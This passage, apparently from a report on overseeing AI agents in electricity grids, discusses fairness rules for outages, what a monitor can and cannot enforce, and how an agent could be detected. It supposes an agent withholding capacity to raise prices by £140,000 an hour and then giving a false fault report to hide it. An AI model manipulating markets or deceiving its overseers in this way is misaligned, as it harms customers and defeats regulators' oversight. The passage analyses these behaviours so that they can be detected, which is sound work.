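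Ammann treats such choices as an open problem for the programme and wants the people affected to deliberate over acceptable risks and specifications. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* similarly argues that moral concerns belong at the centre of a safety analysis. For a power company, this means deciding, before a shortage occurs, who may set the rule. Someone also has to rank the rule against the equipment limits, because the only way to protect an overloaded line may be to disconnect the district that has already lost more power.

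The outage rule is enforceable because it restricts a command that the check can refuse. It should apply only to outages the agent chooses, since a storm can push a district's total over any cap. A monitor can't enforce some other ideas of fairness, such as a requirement that the agent would have made the same choice if the two districts' incomes had been swapped. The record of one evening can't show whether the agent meets that requirement, because it depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. Schneider found the same obstacle with rules about information leaks, which also depend on other possible executions. The company can still test for this kind of bias before deployment by running the agent twice on the same simulated shortage, with the incomes swapped the second time.

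An agent can also raise prices without breaking any physical limit. Suppose demand is 1,000 megawatts and every producer receives the price of the most expensive station running. A company's agent controls 500 megawatts that cost £40 per megawatt-hour to produce. If it offers all of them, the price is £60 and the company earns £10,000 an hour after those costs. If it withholds 100 megawatts, a station that charges £200 has to replace them, and the price rises to £200. The company then earns £64,000 an hour from its remaining 400 megawatts, and customers pay £140,000 an hour more. Both plans can satisfy every line and voltage limit, so a regulator would need cost and availability records to detect the withholding.

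The agent might also give a false reason for withholding the power. If it reports a fault at the station, the meters will show lower output, just as they would after a real fault, and every power balance will hold, so someone has to inspect the station. But if it reports that the extra 100 megawatts would have overloaded a line, the network twin can simulate the full 500 megawatts and show whether that is true.
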